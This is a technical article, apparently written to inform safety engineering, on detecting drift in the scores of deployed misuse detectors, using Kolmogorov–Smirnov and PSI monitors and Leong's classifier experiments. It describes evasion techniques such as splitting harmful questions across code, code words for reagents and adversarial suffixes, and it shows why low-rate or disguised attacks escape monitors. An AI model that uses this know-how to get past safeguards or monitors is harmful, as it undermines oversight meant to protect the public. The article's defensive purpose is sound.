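# Monitoring the scores of deployed activation-based misuse detectors for drift

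## What a misuse detector's scores can reveal once it is deployed

Companies that offer large language models to the public run misuse detectors alongside them. These classifiers check each request, and in some systems the model's reply, for signs that a user wants help with something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network or making a nerve agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists such classifiers among the safeguards on the company's generally released Claude models.

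An activation-based detector uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text to give each request a score, with higher scores meaning misuse is more likely. Before launch, developers measure the detector's accuracy on labeled examples. After launch, the operator has a score for every request but very few labels. The operator can still compare the distribution of live scores with a stored reference and investigate when the two differ. What this comparison can reveal depends on where the scores come from and what can change them.

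### From a request to a score and a flag

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has its own activation, typically a list of several thousand numbers. An activation probe is a small classifier, often linear, that reads these activations and outputs a score. The simplest kind holds one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and averages the result over all tokens in the request:

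z = (1/n) Σ w·x_j + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here n is the number of tokens, x_j the activation of token j, w the list of weights and b a constant. The second line maps z to a score between 0 and 1. For example, a z of −3 gives 0.05, 0 gives 0.5 and 3 gives 0.95. If the score exceeds the detection threshold, the detector flags the request. Depending on the system, a flag may block the reply, send the request to a classifier that uses more compute, or log it for a reviewer.

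To train a probe, developers run labelled requests through the language model, record the activations, and adjust w and b until harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. They don't change the language model. Designs differ in which activations they use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes them from a single layer in the middle of Google's model, while *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joins the activations of all layers of Anthropic's Claude.

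Probes take little extra compute because the language model already has to compute the activations to answer, and the probe only multiplies them by its weights. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model acting as the classifier needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes used six orders of magnitude less compute than medium-sized language models that performed about as well.

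Probes use little compute, but they are less accurate than language-model monitors when false positives must be rare. McKenzie and colleagues tested both on detecting "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical advice, rather than misuse. At a false-positive rate of 1% (the share of benign requests that a detector flags, or here, of low-stakes ones), their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Developers therefore tend to use the probe as a first screen and send doubtful cases to a classifier that uses more compute. Because the probe scores every request, drift monitoring can include requests that no person or second classifier reviews.

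### The Gemini probes and Constitutional Classifiers++

Google DeepMind built its probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary security work and sometimes plain programming. Kramár and colleagues chose the detection threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors. Flags on ordinary traffic carried a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and flags on harmless security questions 2. The weights reflect how rare attacks are, because a detector that flags even a small share of ordinary traffic will produce far more false flags than correct ones.

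Their main finding is that probes trained on short prompts can fail on very long ones. They tested the probes on prompts in which a request sits beside whole code repositories; the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones, because a harmful request of 100 tokens in a million-token prompt contributes only one ten-thousandth of the mean. Another linear probe, which took the highest value of a running average over neighbouring tokens, missed only 1.73% of long attacks. But it flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.01% of short ones, because a maximum over hundreds of thousands of positions has many chances to pick up a stray high value. The design the team selected takes the highest of many attention-weighted averages, each over ten tokens. Without any long prompts in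 training, it missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts.

These findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper represents production traffic only indirectly, through harmless test data that the team drew partly from user traffic after removing personal information. The main text doesn't report a flag rate from the live service or describe any check on the scores after launch.

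Cunningham and colleagues report more data from production. Their system is designed to prevent Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it scores the conversation continuously while Claude writes its reply. A linear probe scores all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier, a separately trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two outputs, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the team ran this system as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries.

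*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper reports it as a share of all queries. Some of the 500 flags may have been correct, and without labels nobody can tell how many. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, but the figure gives no information about missed attacks.

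*Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions monitoring after launch only in its list of contributions, which credits an author with supporting "classifier monitoring in real-world traffic", and does not describe how that monitoring works. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the stricter protections for models that might help people make weapons, gives more detail. It commits the company to offline monitoring with stronger classifiers, tests of consistency across products, and a watch on public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks (prompting tricks that get round the safeguards). It does not name a statistic for comparing live scores with a reference. Neither document gives a first-hand account of a dashboard for tracking drift, though Anthropic may well run one internally, and other laboratories may have described theirs.

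### Why live traffic does not show accuracy

An operator needs true labels to measure a detector's accuracy, but labels for live traffic arrive late, are few, and mostly cover requests the detector has already flagged. The last problem is the most serious. Suppose a million requests contain 100 attempts at misuse, and the detector flags 500 requests but misses 40 of the attempts. Reviewers can read all 500 flagged requests and learn exactly how many were misuse. But the 40 misses are among the other 999,500 requests, and a reviewer who reads 1,000 of those at random would find 0.04 misses on average, so even a large review programme could run for years without detecting a problem.

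A failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 illustrates how late human judgements can arrive and how few there can be. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with the models and rate them, from May 2025 until April 2026. Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review every human turn from that period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, most of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards). Staff read the 62 that came from neither source, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. People therefore judged only 92 transcripts from eleven months of traffic, most of them selected by the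 model.

### Live scores as a mixture

Scores have none of these gaps, so operators use them instead. They usually start with a reference window, a stored set of scores from a period they consider normal. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that collects this window before monitoring starts and then keeps it fixed. If the window kept updating from live traffic, it would gradually absorb a slow change and treat it as normal.

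Write F(s) for the share of requests with a score of s or less. When a new source of requests joins the old traffic, the live distribution is a mixture:

F_live = (1 − π) F_ref + π F_new

F_ref is the distribution in the reference window, F_new that of the new source, and π the mixing rate, the share of live requests that come from the new source. The source may be an attacker, but it may equally be a group of harmless customers. Subtracting F_ref from both sides gives

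F_live − F_ref = π (F_new − F_ref)

so the gap that a monitor can find is the product of how much new traffic there is and how different it looks. The gap can never exceed π. If attacks make up 0.1% of requests, no point of the distribution moves by more than a tenth of a percentage point, however strange the attacks. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* counts this dilution by benign traffic among the things that make it hard to test batches of prompts for attacks.

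A gap of that size is easier to detect at the top of the score distribution than near the middle. Near the middle, a share estimated from 10,000 requests has a standard error of about half a percentage point, five times the gap. Fewer normal requests score at the top. If 5 in 10,000 requests normally exceed the detection threshold and ten attacks all score above it, the count rises from about 5 to about 15, which would rarely happen by chance. Attacks that score low are harder to detect this way because they are mixed in with many more normal requests.

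Drift is any change in the score distribution relative to the reference, whatever its cause. A flag marks a single request whose score exceeds the detection threshold, while the drift monitor raises an alarm when the scores across a whole stream appear to have changed. The false-positive rate applies to flags, and the false-alarm rate is how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing it should report has changed. A false-alarm rate means little without a stated period or stream length, because a monitor that runs long enough will almost always raise an alarm eventually.

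A detector's false positive rate and its drift monitor's false alarm rate do not determine each other. A detector can wrongly flag one benign request in two thousand, steadily, for a year, and give the drift monitor no reason to alarm. Conversely, a monitor can raise an alarm when there is no drift, and someone then has to investigate it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested monitors for safety classifiers, each calibrated to raise a false alarm on at most 30% of drift-free streams. One monitor tracked the share of requests on which the classifier had low confidence. That share was 6.1% in the calibration data and 7.3% in the harmless live traffic, and the difference set off the monitor in all 90 runs. The runs were variants of a single drift-free stream, so the result is closer to one failure than to 90 separate ones, but any service might see a mismatch of that size from one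 month to the next.

### Four causes of drift

The most common cause of drift is presumably a change in the mix of benign users. Take the running-average probe from the Gemini tests and suppose that long coding prompts grow from 1% to 5% of harmless traffic, perhaps because a new programming tool has become popular. At the two flag rates that Kramár and colleagues measured, the share of harmless requests flagged rises from 1.14% to 1.64%. Constitutional Classifiers++ offers a comparison from real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for one of their earlier designs so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, where different people were asking different things, it refused 0.038%.

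Misuse of a known kind may also become more frequent. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) follows groups that misused Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and it stresses that AI lets attackers work faster and with fewer resources. If one such group automates its work and sends ten times as many requests of a kind the detector recognises, more requests will get high scores. The operator needs to know about this even though the detector is working as well as before, but cannot distinguish it from the harmless case by the number of flags. With the same Gemini probe, the rise from 1.14% to 1.64% would also occur if short attacks of the tested kind went from nothing to about 0.6% of requests.

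A new kind of attack can change the scores less. Cunningham and colleagues describe two that got past Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. Attackers either scattered a harmful question across a codebase as innocent-looking functions and had the model put it together, or told the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for reagents. The classifiers examined prompts and replies separately, and each looked harmless by itself. F_new is then close to F_ref in the mixture formula, so the gap is nearly zero at any mixing rate. Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find better disguises.

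Finally, the change may be in the operator's model, probe or the pipeline that connects them, while user behavior stays the same. An update to the language model can alter the activations under a probe trained on the old version. This affects every request at once, so π is effectively 1 and the shift is not diluted. A pipeline can also fail without producing any scores, which leaves a monitor that compares distributions with nothing to compare. The Next Web reports that one internal setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms switched off both blocking and logging. Comparing the number of requests served with the number scored would have exposed the gap on the first day.

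### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

A hypothetical example shows how weakly drift and accuracy are related. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.9 and we sort 10,000 requests into three bands by score.

| Traffic | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 (flagged) | Benign requests flagged | Misuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 9,410 | 500 | 90 | 10 of 9,900 | 20 of 100 |
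| More security students | 8,410 | 1,500 | 90 | 10 of 9,900 | 20 of 100 |
| Disguised attack | 9,410 | 500 | 90 | 10 of 9,800 | 120 of 200 |

When a cybersecurity course begins, 1,000 harmless requests, a tenth of all traffic, move from the lowest band into the middle one. Any reasonable monitor will raise an alarm. Yet no score has crossed the threshold, so the detector makes the same decisions and the same errors as before.

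In the disguised attack, 100 new misuse requests replace 100 benign ones and score like ordinary traffic, with 95 in the lowest band and 5 in the middle. The totals in the three bands match the reference exactly, but the share of misuse that the detector misses rises from 20% to 60%. More scores would not reveal the change, because the two score distributions are the same and only the labels differ.

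Changes on the operator's side can also come close to this. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues shifted the internal representations under a safety classifier by about one degree of angle. The classifier's ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance level, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. The shifts were artificial, and a real model update may do more or less damage. A monitor might notice a 14% drop, but its operator would have no reason to conclude that the detector had stopped working, since a change in the mix of users could lower average confidence by as much. To tell the two apart, the operator needs information from outside the stream of scores: a label, a second classifier's output for the same request, or a stored prompt whose score is already known.

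## A Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor tested on four safety classifiers

An operator who has only scores needs a rule for how far two sets of them must differ before anyone investigates. One such rule uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which dates from the 1930s. The statistic requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, takes a few lines of code to compute, and ranges from 0 to 1. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, by Jun Wen Leong, tests a KS monitor on four safety classifiers that read text and return a probability that the text is unsafe. None of the four is an activation probe. The monitor uses only the scores, so the same procedure would run on a probe's output, but its detection delays and false-alarm rates could be quite different.

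### The largest gap between two curves

For each score s, compare the share of reference scores at or below s with the share of live scores at or below s. The KS statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares at any s:

D = max over s of |F_live(s) − F_ref(s)|

Suppose the reference window holds the five scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, and the live window holds 0.04, 0.30, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. We can find D by hand by sorting all ten scores and updating both shares at each step.

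| Score s | Window it comes from | Reference share at or below s | Live share at or below s | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | reference | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.04 | live | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.05 | reference | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | reference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | reference | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | live | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.55 | live | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | reference | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
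| 0.70 | live | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | live | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The gap is largest at 0.20, where it reaches 0.6, so D = 0.6. With so few scores, this is weak evidence that the two windows differ in distribution. If both came from the same distribution, each of the 252 ways to split ten ranked scores into two groups of five would be equally likely, and 90 of them (36%) have a gap of at least 0.6. With five scores in each window, only complete separation (D = 1) would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

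The statistic depends only on the order of the scores. D stays at 0.6 if the top live score rises from 0.90 to 0.99, or if every score is replaced with z, the raw sum that a linear probe computes before squashing it into the range from 0 to 1. Operators therefore get the same alarms whether they monitor z or the squashed score. D also has no sign, so a rise and a fall in live scores can produce the same value. A rise may mean more misuse of a kind the detector recognises, while a fall may mean that the detector has stopped recognising something, so the direction is worth recording next to D.

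### Why a running monitor needs a higher threshold

Textbooks give an approximate critical value for one comparison between n live scores and m reference scores. If the two distributions are the same, D exceeds

1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

about 5% of the time. For two windows of 100 scores this comes to 0.192.

A deployed monitor makes many comparisons. In *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004) described the usual arrangement, in which one window stays fixed as the reference and a second slides forward with each new item. They pointed out that each slide is another test, and that running more tests makes an unusual sample more likely to turn up by chance. They also proposed running several pairs of windows side by side, because small windows catch sudden large changes and large windows catch smaller changes that last. Their scheme restarts the reference after every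 reported change, which would be risky for a misuse detector because an attack that had just set off an alarm would become part of the new reference.

On a stream of 500 requests with two windows of 100, Leong's monitor can first raise an alarm at request 200, which leaves about 300 comparisons. These are far from independent, since neighbouring live windows share 99 of their 100 scores. If they were independent, a 5% chance of error in each would make a false alarm practically certain. Even with the overlap, the live window is fully replaced three times before the stream ends, which gives more chances for a false alarm. Every comparison also uses the same 100 reference scores, so if those happen to be unusual, they widen the gap between the two windows' score distributions throughout the stream.

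Leong set the alarm threshold by simulation. The monitor ran on 50 streams of harmless prompts, and the threshold was the 97th percentile of the largest D from each stream. Taking the maximum over a whole stream accounts for the overlap between windows without a formula. In one of the paper's comparisons, with 100 scores in each window, the threshold was 0.292. By the textbook approximation, a single comparison would exceed that value about once in 2,500 tries. The KS detector in scikit-multiflow, a general-purpose Python library for streaming data, is less strict. Its default significance level is 0.5% for each comparison, and the documentation for the detector, *skmultiflow.drift_detection.KSWIN*, recommends staying below 1%.

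A threshold set this way depends on the two or three highest of 50 values, so another set of 50 streams could move it noticeably. It also applies only to streams about as long as the simulated ones, because a longer stream is more likely to cross the threshold by chance. An operator who calibrates on 500 requests and then runs the monitor for a month should expect false alarms.

The formula also assumes that scores are independent, but many scores on a live service aren't. Ten messages from one conversation about the same piece of code will probably get similar scores, so in the extreme case a window of 1,000 messages from 100 such conversations holds little more information than 100 separate requests. The simulated streams reproduce this dependence only if they keep each conversation's messages together. Leong suggests sampling across separate sessions, which reduces the dependence but may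 not remove it.

### A larger reference lowers the threshold

Part of the chance variation in D comes from the reference window, and an operator can usually reduce that part easily by storing more scores from a normal period. When Leong replaced a reference of 100 scores with one of 500, the threshold fell from 0.292 to 0.187. In a test where paraphrased harmful prompts rose to 30% of the stream over 50 requests, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with the small reference and in all 10 with the large one. Leong had reported in an earlier version of the paper that a rival method had an advantage at low mixing rates, but withdrew the claim after finding that the rival had used the 500-score reference while the KS monitor had used only 100 scores.

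This fall probably overstates what an operator would gain. The textbook formula predicts that the threshold will drop by 23% when the reference grows from 100 to 500 scores and the live window stays at 100, but Leong's threshold dropped by 36%. A likely reason is that the calibration windows came from the same 500 scores that made up the larger reference, so they matched it better than fresh traffic would.

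With a live window of 100, increasing the reference size m lowers the critical value from 0.192 (for equal windows) toward a limit of 1.36/√100 = 0.136. Going below that limit requires a longer live window, which takes more time to fill with new traffic.

### The 800 runs

Leong's main experiment combined four classifiers, five kinds of change, 20 random seeds and two window sizes (100 and 200 scores), for a total of 800 runs. Two of the classifiers are small models with 86 million parameters each. One is a version of DeBERTa that Leong trained on labelled safety data, and the other is KoalaAI's Text-Moderation, which Leong retrained on the same data. The other two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters respectively, which their developers trained to judge safety.

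In every run the stream began with 500 harmless prompts. The first 100 or 200 scores became the frozen reference. From position 501 onward, all 300 remaining prompts came from one of five changed sets:

- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased;
- prompts in Singlish, a Singaporean mixture of English and other languages;
- harmful passages inside long, otherwise harmless conversations;
- real jailbreaks from public collections;
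- harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that an optimisation procedure had chosen to lower a classifier's score.

The reference prompts were all harmless and most of the new prompts were harmful, so the experiment measures how quickly a monitor reacts when a stream goes from no misuse to nearly all misuse. In the mixture formula, π jumps from 0 to nearly 1. A real attack on a public service would raise π by only a tiny fraction of that amount.

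Leong counted a run as a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a paired control stream of 500 harmless prompts raised no alarm. The monitor met this standard in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. The average detection delay was 39.7 requests with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. A large service receives forty requests in seconds, but the delay would be that short only if nearly every request after the change belonged to the attack.

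These delays arise because the window fills gradually. After k requests from the new source, k/w of the scores in the live window of size w come from it, so the gap grows in proportion to k. At the average delay, about 40% of the scores in the 100-score window came from the changed prompts. The share was about 23% in the 200-score window because larger samples allow a lower threshold, but reaching that share took a few more requests.

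A smaller follow-up using real jailbreak text with DeBERTa and Llama Guard gave similar results. The monitor detected the change in 17 of 20 runs, after 32.6 requests on average. Detection was slower when the change was gradual. When paraphrased prompts replaced harmless ones over 50 requests, the monitor on DeBERTa took 94 requests to raise an alarm. When the replacement took 200 requests, the monitor took 210 and missed one of ten streams. Both delays come from the weaker set-up with 100 reference scores.

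### The failures were false alarms

The monitor raised an alarm at some point on all 800 changed streams, so none of the remaining 106 runs failed because of a missed change. In 68 of them the alarm came before the change, and in 45 the monitor raised an alarm on the control stream; seven runs had both problems. The 86.8% figure therefore mostly reflects how often the monitor reacted to harmless prompts. A higher threshold would have removed some of these failures but made the delays longer.

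The control streams give false-alarm rates per 500 harmless prompts of 2.0% for Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa. These estimates are imperfect because all the controls for a classifier used the same 500 prompts, and one of the 50 calibration streams used them too. The threshold was therefore set partly on the data used to test it.

The 68 early alarms give a second estimate of the false-alarm rate, from a different pool of harmless prompts but again over 500 positions. Early alarms occurred in 13.0% of streams for DeBERTa, 8.5% for Text-Moderation, 7.5% for ShieldGemma and 5.0% for Llama Guard. Three of the four rates are higher than in the controls, and Text-Moderation's is four times as high. This estimate is also imperfect because the runs reuse one pool of 500 prompts, but it suggests that the 2% figure is optimistic.

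Leong checked whether the width of each classifier's score distribution on harmless prompts explained the ranking, and it did not. This is consistent with how D is calculated. It depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching a distribution should not by itself produce false alarms. Noise in the thresholds, rather than a property of the classifiers, could account for at least some of the spread between them, though Leong did not test this.

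Even a 2% chance of a false alarm per 500 requests would produce about 40 false alarms a day on a service with a million daily requests. This estimate assumes that the monitor restarts after every 500 requests and that harmless traffic stays as uniform as the prompts in the experiment.

### The order of the classifiers changes with the attack

The detection delay depended on both the classifier and the kind of change. The table gives the mean number of requests between the change and the alarm, averaged over both window sizes and only the 694 successful runs.

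| Kind of change | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long conversations | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

On paraphrases, the monitor needed two to three times as many requests with the two large classifiers as with the two small ones, a difference that remained significant after Leong corrected for the number of comparisons. On adversarial suffixes, it needed the most requests with DeBERTa and the fewest with Text-Moderation, which has the same architecture and size. The monitor was therefore faster with the large classifiers than with DeBERTa only, which is weak evidence about small classifiers in general. The difference between small and large classifiers on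 suffixes was also much smaller than on paraphrases, and it was not significant after the correction (adjusted p = 0.077).

Long delays may indicate that the classifier is performing badly. If a classifier gave every harmful prompt a higher score than any harmless one, the gap in a 100-score window would grow by 1/100 with each new request, and a threshold near 0.29 would raise an alarm after about 30. A delay of 70 or 90 suggests that many harmful prompts received scores in the same range as harmless ones. The monitor is then slowest where the detector is probably missing the most harmful prompts. Leong did not test delay as a measure of classifier performance, and refusals explain part of the pattern. GPT-4o refused to paraphrase some of the prompts, so 14–20% of the reviewed paraphrases were refusals, as were 20–30% of the Singlish set. In a small check, removing the refusals that Leong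 could identify from the paraphrases shortened Llama Guard's delay from 66.6 to 60.8 requests and left DeBERTa's almost unchanged.

The row for long conversations is flawed because the test software cut every prompt to its first 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300 prompts the harmful passage came later, so in those cases the classifiers read only harmless text. The monitor on DeBERTa still raised its alarm after 24.5 requests on average, of which only about eight would have contained any harmful text. Most of the gap probably came from the harmless text around the harmful passages, which looked different from the reference. An operator who received that alarm could not have told from D whether the new traffic was dangerous.

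The monitor failed in the opposite way on suffixes that worked. Leong selected 22 suffixes that had turned DeBERTa's verdict from unsafe to safe, and tested them separately. These attacks scored about 0.01, the same as ordinary harmless prompts, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The set is very small, and the 1,000-character limit removed the suffix from four of the 22 prompts. Even so, the result is what the mixture formula predicts when F_new is close to F_ref. The alarms in the suffix row must therefore have depended largely on attacks that DeBERTa still recognised.

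Leong, the sole author, has corrected the paper repeatedly. The current version lists nineteen corrections, including one to the KS code. Safety classifiers give many harmless prompts almost the same score near zero, and the old code measured the gap before it had counted all the tied scores in both windows, which made D too large. Leong fixed the error and reran all 800 runs. The time of the alarm changed in 92 of them, but detections rose only from 693 to 694. The mistake therefore seems to have had little effect on the main figures, though these cover only four classifiers on constructed streams. The code and results are public, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently.

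### Why small attacks escape

Under the mixture formula, the expected gap is at most the mixing rate π, and it equals π only if every attack scores higher than every normal request.

Take this best case and give both windows n scores. For the gap to reach the textbook critical value, π must be at least 1.36 × √(2/n). Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n ≈ 2 × 1.36² / π² ≈ 3.7 / π²

| Mixing rate | Scores needed in each window | Attacks among the live scores |
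|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92 | 18 |
| 5% | 1,480 | 74 |
| 1% | 37,000 | 370 |
| 0.1% | 3.7 million | 3,700 |

Cutting the mixing rate to a tenth makes the required window a hundred times larger, so the attacker can make ten times as many attempts before the gap is detectable. At these window sizes the gap only just reaches the critical value, so the monitor would detect the attack about half the time. Leong's simulation of steady low-rate attacks is consistent with this. With a window of 100, the KS monitor needed a mixing rate of 20% to detect four attacks in five.

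Real conditions mostly require larger windows. If attack scores overlap with normal ones, so that the largest gap between the two curves is 0.5, the required n is four times as large. Repeated checks also raise the threshold. Using 0.292 instead of 0.192 for windows of 100 multiplies n by 2.3, and if the same ratio holds for larger windows, detecting an attack at 1% of traffic requires about 85,000 scores in each window. A very large reference window at most halves the number of live scores required.

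Much of this difficulty arises because the KS test applies one threshold to gaps everywhere in the distribution, although chance gaps are much smaller at the ends than in the middle. In the earlier example, ten attacks among 10,000 requests tripled the number of flags from 5 to 15. They shift the distribution by only 0.001, while the KS critical value for two windows of 10,000 is 0.019. Kifer and colleagues noted more generally that a fall from 10% to nothing may matter more than a fall from 50% to 40%, and proposed a distance that accounts for the relative size of a change. For a misuse detector, this is a reason to track the flag rate separately from D. The flag count won't help with attacks that score low, and the KS monitor would need even more than the 3.7 million scores in the table to detect those.

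A longer window makes the monitor more sensitive to harmless changes in traffic as well as to attacks. On a service with a million requests a day, a window of 3.7 million requests takes almost four days to fill, and ordinary traffic changes in that time as weekday users give way to weekend ones. If harmless requests from some unusual source grow by 0.1% of traffic and score as high as the attack would, they produce the same gap. Leong saw a related effect at a window of only 100, where mixing several kinds of harmless prompt raised the false-alarm rate about fivefold.

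## The population stability index, a credit-scoring rule applied to misuse scores

Banks dealt with late labels long before AI companies did. A bank that scores loan applicants on their probability of default may wait a year to find out who stopped paying. In the meantime, it can check whether current applicants still resemble the ones it used to build the model. Banks usually do this with the population stability index (PSI), which sorts scores into bins and adds up how much each bin's share has changed. Vendors of monitoring software have adopted the index along with the banks' two fixed limits for interpreting it, usually 0.1 and 0.25. For misuse scores, these limits are far too high to detect a small attack on a busy service, yet the PSI of a small sample often exceeds them by chance.

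### From credit scorecards to monitoring dashboards

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the PSI's name and thresholds to *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, a 1994 book by E. M. Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean the bank has to rebuild its model. The formula comes from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who published it in the 1940s.

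Standard software made the index easy to use. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, mention versions in SAS and R, two common statistics packages. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, writes that a high value can lead to an internal investigation at a bank or an audit by the Federal Reserve, even though the limits have no stated error rates.

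Vendors that monitor machine-learning models seem to have taken the index directly from banking. *Measuring Data Drift*, an explanation by the vendor Fiddler AI, cites a credit-scoring textbook and Yurdakul's dissertation. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes a monitoring product that uses about ten bins and limits of 0.1 and 0.2. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the same limits. Nobody appears to have published a test of PSI on the scores of an activation probe, so what follows applies the formula to hypothetical traffic.

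### What the formula measures

Let q_j be the share of reference scores in bin j, and P_j the share of live scores in the same bin. Then

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j)

The two factors in each bin's term are both positive when the bin's share rises and both negative when it falls, so every change adds to the total. The index is zero only if all the shares match. A bin that grows from 10% to 20% adds 0.069, while one that shrinks from 10% to 5% adds 0.035.

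The index is also the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences. The first, Σ P_j ln(P_j/q_j), is the average over live requests of the logarithm of the bin's share of live traffic divided by its share of reference traffic. The second swaps the live and reference windows. Swapping the windows can change each divergence but not their sum, so statisticians call PSI a symmetrised divergence.

PSI doesn't depend on the order of the bins, as Tom (2022) points out in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*. If every bin starts with the same share, moving 5% of requests from the lowest bin to the next one up changes PSI as much as moving them to the highest. Folpmers (2021) also objects, in *Probability of Default*, that the index doesn't account for how risky each bin is.

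In the earlier three-band example, the harmless increase in security students has a PSI of 0.12, high enough for an investigation under Lewis's rule, while the disguised attack has a PSI of zero.

### An attack in the top bin

Now suppose an operator divides the reference scores into ten bins of 10% each and an attack begins whose requests all land in the top bin. At a mixing rate of π, the top bin's share becomes 0.1 + 0.9π and each of the other nine falls to 0.1(1 − π). The top bin contributes 0.9π ln(1 + 9π) and the other nine together contribute −0.9π ln(1 − π), so

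PSI = 0.9π [ln(1 + 9π) − ln(1 − π)]

| Mixing rate | Live share in the top bin | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.09% | 0.000009 |
| 1% | 10.9% | 0.0009 |
| 5% | 14.5% | 0.019 |
| 12.5% | 21.3% | 0.10 |
| 21% | 28.9% | 0.25 |

With a million requests a day, an attacker could send 10,000 of them, all with high scores, and the index would stay at less than a hundredth of the lower limit of 0.1. It reaches that limit only when about one request in eight is an attack.

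For small π the formula is close to 9π², so cutting the mixing rate to a tenth cuts the index to a hundredth, while the KS gap shrinks only to a tenth. This does not make PSI a weaker test, because its chance variation is also very small in large samples. The problem is the fixed limits, which are not adjusted for that small variation.

### One limit, different sample sizes

Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*, describe two ways to interpret a measure such as PSI. An analyst can use a rule of thumb, which is hard to justify statistically, or calculate a critical value, which is how large the measure would get by chance if nothing had changed. They report from the literature that the critical value falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of groups, at least when the groups are of equal size.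 Lewis's limits do not adjust for sample size or the number of groups.

Yurdakul and Naranjo worked out the size of this effect. As Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, restates their result, if n reference scores and m live scores come from the same distribution, the rescaled index

nm/(n + m) × PSI

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where r is the number of bins. The approximation improves as the samples grow. With ten bins, a chi-square variable with 9 degrees of freedom averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 about 5% of the time. For a false-alarm rate of 5% in a single comparison, the alarm threshold for PSI is therefore 16.9 × (1/n + 1/m).

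The table shows this for two windows of equal size. The last column gives the mixing rate at which the monitor, using the calibrated threshold, would detect the top-bin attack about half the time.

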